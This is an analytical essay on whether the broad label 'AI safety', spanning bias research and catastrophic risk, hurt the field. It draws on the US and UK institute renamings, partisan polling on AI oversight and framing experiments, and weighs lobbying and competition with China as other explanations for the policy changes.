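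Smith, who runs a program on responsible AI at Berkeley, thinks this echoes a January executive order in which Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." The order would explain why NIST removed "responsible AI" and "AI fairness," both common names for work on bias, but not why it also removed "AI safety." If the drafters thought "AI safety" was another name for that work, its removal is the clearest harm the shared label has done.

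The officials who deleted "AI safety" may also have known what it meant. A month earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and an official who associated the phrase only with bioweapons could have deleted it to follow the vice president's position. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. That sounds like an agency carrying out an order, which its staff could do without having any view of what safety research is.

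Conservatives outside the government had also been looking at the institute, and at least one group was specific about what it disliked. On March 7, 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a legal organization, requested documents that the institute and its consortium of outside partners had produced before Trump's inauguration. It asked officials to search for "misinformation," "disinformation," "harmful bias" and "bias" in the same paragraph as words like "model." None of these terms concerns weapons or loss of control.

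The work the lawyers were looking for was part of the institute's mandate, so they would probably have sent the same letter if it had been called the AI Testing Institute. The problem in this case came from giving one organization several jobs, not from its name.

At his confirmation hearing in early 2025, Lutnick was "full of praise" for NIST, especially its AI work, according to Fortune (2025), and said that its scientists "understand AI technology." About four months later he associated the institute with censorship. It seems more likely that he had adopted his administration's language than that he had learned something new in between. Fortune, writing when layoffs threatened the institute, thought that gutting it would fit Trump's "antipathy toward his predecessor's policies" and a wider trend of putting innovation first, neither of which requires anyone to misunderstand the word "safety."

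Some of the work has since resumed. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organizations, as the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop called this part of a "trend away from safety," but NIST said it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups, which has "bias effects" in its name, works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. Its work is meant to let intelligence analysts rely on language models.

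If the group on chemical and biological security had to restart, it must have stopped, even though almost nobody in either party objects to such work. Confusion over "safety" may have contributed to the gap, as may the layoffs or the ordinary disruption when a new administration takes over its predecessor's project.

### What bias researchers lost

When the British government announced a new name for its AI Safety Institute, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the institute, and it was now unclear whether it had any other plan for them. He mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain,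 and warned that neglecting such risks could turn public opinion against AI.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations." He was particularly worried that if the government stopped asking what training data companies use, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

It is hard to say how much work on bias Britain lost. The institute's first published tests had not covered bias, and Kyle said his department would deal with the subject elsewhere. Britain mainly lost a public commitment to that work and a claim on the budget of its best-known AI institute.

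The label contributed more to this loss than to any other. Bias was part of the institute's remit because ministers had defined safety to include it, and it fell outside the remit when they chose a word that did not. The renaming would not have affected a separate institute for fairness. But if the fields had had separate names, the government might never have founded such an institute, and bias researchers would never have had what they lost in 2025.

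In the United States, the word "safety" explains much less of what happened to research on bias. Researchers got into trouble because of what they studied, and any accurate name for it would have attracted the same attention. The Associated Press reports that the Trump administration cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their past efforts to "advance equity" and reduce biased outputs. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor lawful speech.

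Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, developed a skin-tone scale that Google uses to make its cameras and image tools work for more people. He told the news agency that he did not expect Google to remove it, since dozens of products already depend on it. But he said funding for similar projects could "absolutely" fall.

Smith and her colleagues measured a kind of harm that people might stop measuring. They wrote to ChatGPT in ten varieties of English. Its answers to messages in varieties such as African American and Indian English contained 25% more demeaning content and were 15% more condescending than its answers to messages in standard American and British English. A company that never made this comparison would not know about the difference.

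Alondra Nelson pointed to a cost of the opposite kind, which comes from giving one problem two names. She told the Associated Press that anyone who calls an AI system ideologically biased has already accepted that algorithmic bias is a problem, as she and others had been saying for years. She still did not expect the two sides to cooperate, because their different names for the problem would keep them seeing it as two. She may be underrating the disagreement, though. Trump's officials and the researchers both object to slanted outputs, but a correction that looks fair to one side, such as showing more women among surgeons, can look slanted to the other.

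### Public opinion in the two parties

If ordinary Republicans had come to think "AI safety" meant censorship, they should support measures against losing control of AI noticeably less than Democrats do. Three polls from 2026 allow a rough check. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from the same month. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group.

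| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Safety testing before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
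| The government should test the most capable models for national security | 56% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |

Republicans are clearly less alarmed than Democrats about AI in general, but they want control over it almost as much. The AP-NORC poll, which used a better sample than the AI Policy Institute's volunteer panels, had similar results. About eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most people in both parties (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

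The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to the dispute over names. Republicans liked national security testing more than Democrats did, as the people who renamed the two institutes might have hoped, but Republicans liked "safety" testing even more, by seven points. The voters also preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI opportunity by 69% to 19%. Vance had drawn nearly the same contrast in Paris and favored opportunity.

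These questions may have cleared up any confusion before people answered. When the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory standards, for instance, it explained that they would prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, which is hard to mistake for content moderation. Gallup came closer to testing the phrase "AI safety" on its own. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Majorities in every major subgroup wanted to keep the rules. "Data security" may have attracted some of that support, but "AI safety" evidently did not deter many people.

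A single poll can't show the source of the remaining gap of more than 20 points in the first two rows. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found much the same pattern as one from 2022: AI was not a polarized issue, though the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarizing in any of the three countries.

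So the two parties do not seem to have moved far apart in the years when ChatGPT began refusing requests and Gemini generated its images of the founding fathers. If they are moving apart now, the argument over slowing AI down is a likelier reason than chatbot moderation. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, and Trump has resisted it. Many Republicans probably follow his lead, as partisans usually do with a president of their own party.

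Surveys of the public's general mood about AI don't help answer this question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew's, 52% of people were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. But someone furious about a "woke" chatbot and someone who fears extinction would both say "concerned."

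### Experiments on wording

An experiment could separate these possibilities by describing the same policy or institution as "AI safety" to some people, "AI security" to others and "catastrophic risk" to the rest. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest thing to it is a small part of the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

In the experiment reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, all the researchers read a definition of "AI safety research" as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. A random portion of them also saw a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Everyone then said how much society should prioritize AI safety research. If association with bias mitigation harms the field, the people who saw the fifth example should have given AI safety research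 lower priority than the others did.

They did not. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. With 1,329 people, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.15 standard deviations or more, which is still small. The result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is therefore good evidence against a large effect on these people at that time.

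The study is weaker evidence about the wider dispute. The participants were researchers, who presumably already had opinions about safety, and they answered before the Gemini episode. The added example was respectable research, quite unlike a chatbot's refusal to tell a joke. And because everyone rated the whole field, seeing bias on the list may have raised some researchers' ratings and lowered others', leaving the average unchanged.

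Other experiments vary what people read about AI, but not the label.

- Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of robots and menacing movie machines made no difference by themselves.
- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI's dangers on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.
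- In April 2023 a polling firm asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, with no context, with an argument in favor, or with arguments on both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%.

Framing can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all. The message test also suggests that if people lack interest in extinction, the reason may instead be that they find the subject itself remote or unpleasant, whatever it is called.

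Differences between polls are even harder to interpret than differences within one. The AI Policy Institute found between 59% and 78% support for federal oversight across eight questions, but each question proposed something different. Its poll found much more concern among voters over 65 than among the young, but Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The polls used different questions and samples, so either result could be correct.

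In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people compare pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals vary in whether they aim at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or companies do the regulating, and whether the rules are national or international. Comparing many such choices lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's support. Someone could adapt this design, but safety and innovation are two different aims, while the dispute here is about different names for one aim.

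Researchers could isolate the effect of the name by describing a public body that tests whether the most capable models can help with weapons or show signs that they might escape control. They would randomly call it an AI safety institute, an AI security institute or a catastrophic risk institute, and keep the rest of the text the same. Half the people in each group would also read that the body checks chatbots for offensive and biased answers. If support fell only among that half, the cause would be the extra work, not the name. Before showing the description, the researchers should ask people what they expect a body with that name to do, since it isn't certain that much of the public is confused.

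If about 70% of Republicans supported the institute under one name, the study would need roughly 1,300 Republicans for each name to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. The AI Policy Institute's poll had about 339 Republicans altogether. Recruiting engineers and congressional staff would also be worthwhile, because most of the alleged damage happened among people like them.

### Lobbying, China and dislike of regulation

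Krueger thinks the administration and technology companies have dismissed concerns including unemployment, killer robots and extinction as "woke." He adds that the field made this easier, because racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. He is not sure how well the tactic has worked, beyond some rebranding as "AI security," and he considers the damage limited.

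He is probably right that people have used the association this way. When Trump signed the order on "woke AI" in July 2025, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their AI models (Michigan Public, 2025). The order itself calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential" threat to reliable AI, which applies the gravest term in catastrophic-risk research to an argument about chatbots' opinions. But opponents of AI regulation have had other reasons too, and those might have been enough without the association.

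Industry lobbying also contributed to the push for fewer rules. The headline *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) treats the two halves of that month's policy as separate. Companies would have wanted fewer rules even without the controversy over Gemini's images.

The fight over state laws fits this explanation well. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half of voters wanted to let states act until Congress does. Yet Trump signed his order against state regulation in December 2025. Most of the public, including most Republicans, was on the other side, so he can't have been giving in to voters who had mistaken safety for censorship.

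Trump cites competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* lists Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz among those who have argued that regulation could cause America to lose its lead. The firm surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 and found that they consistently chose rules when presented with this trade-off. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China highly important, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats.

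Misreadings of Chinese documents on "AI safety" could strengthen this argument, but an official might also distrust China for reasons unrelated to translation.

People who dislike regulation in general can also oppose AI safety laws without misunderstanding what "AI safety" means. Someone who thinks a federal regulator would be slow and favor large companies can object to a law about nerve agents as readily as to one about hate speech.

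One way to compare these causes is to look at what happened when supporters of regulation took bias and speech out of their proposals. The state laws on frontier AI leave out both almost entirely, and Trump's December order threatens them anyway. Opponents lost their best argument about censorship but continued to make others. When Sacks argued with Amodei in August 2026, he complained about regulatory capture and bureaucracy.

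The label may still have done some harm. Investors who dislike regulation can't easily interest the average voter in start-ups' compliance costs, but voters understand complaints about "woke AI" without explanation. Associating safety with "woke AI" may have brought these investors allies they would otherwise have lacked, and it may have given officials an easy excuse to drop the word "safety" from the instructions of March 2025. But lobbying, China and distrust of regulators can explain most of the policy without this association, so Krueger's estimate of limited damage seems about right.

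### What the broad name brought in

People who prefer the broad name say its main benefits are respectability, allies and money. Respectability is the best documented. The mild name and the cleaning-robot examples in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped make the subject acceptable at mainstream conferences, but they left extinction out of the conversation.

The case for allies rests on what people care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that existential risk is the weakest theme with the public and that jobs and children are the strongest. If that is right, a movement that talks only about extinction is relying on its least persuasive argument. A campaign that covered both jobs and extinction would suit Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders. He was most worried about a line of self-driving trucks taking his job, but he also brought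 up the *Terminator* films.

Some evidence suggests that a package of protections can win people over. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them without special rules for AI, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with protections ranging from safeguards against extreme risks to retraining for workers, only 38% chose the ban. The poll can't show which part of the package persuaded voters. In any case, the package contained nothing about bias or chatbots' speech, and groups can campaign together for a list of demands without calling every item "safety."

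The effect on funding is harder to trace. Fearnley and Habli point out that the boundaries of a discipline affect who gets funding and whose expertise counts, so a broad field could bring catastrophic-risk researchers grants that a narrow one would not, or could equally make them share the grants they already had. More than 280 organizations joined the American consortium when it had "safety" in its name and a broad mandate. Some would presumably have stayed away from a body concerned only with human extinction, but companies also had an interest in joining any group that would write standards for their products.

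The 2023 experiment on AI researchers is evidence against this benefit as much as against the cost. If a broader definition attracted support, the researchers who saw bias mitigation on the list should have wanted AI safety research to get higher priority than the others did, but both groups wanted it to get about the same priority.
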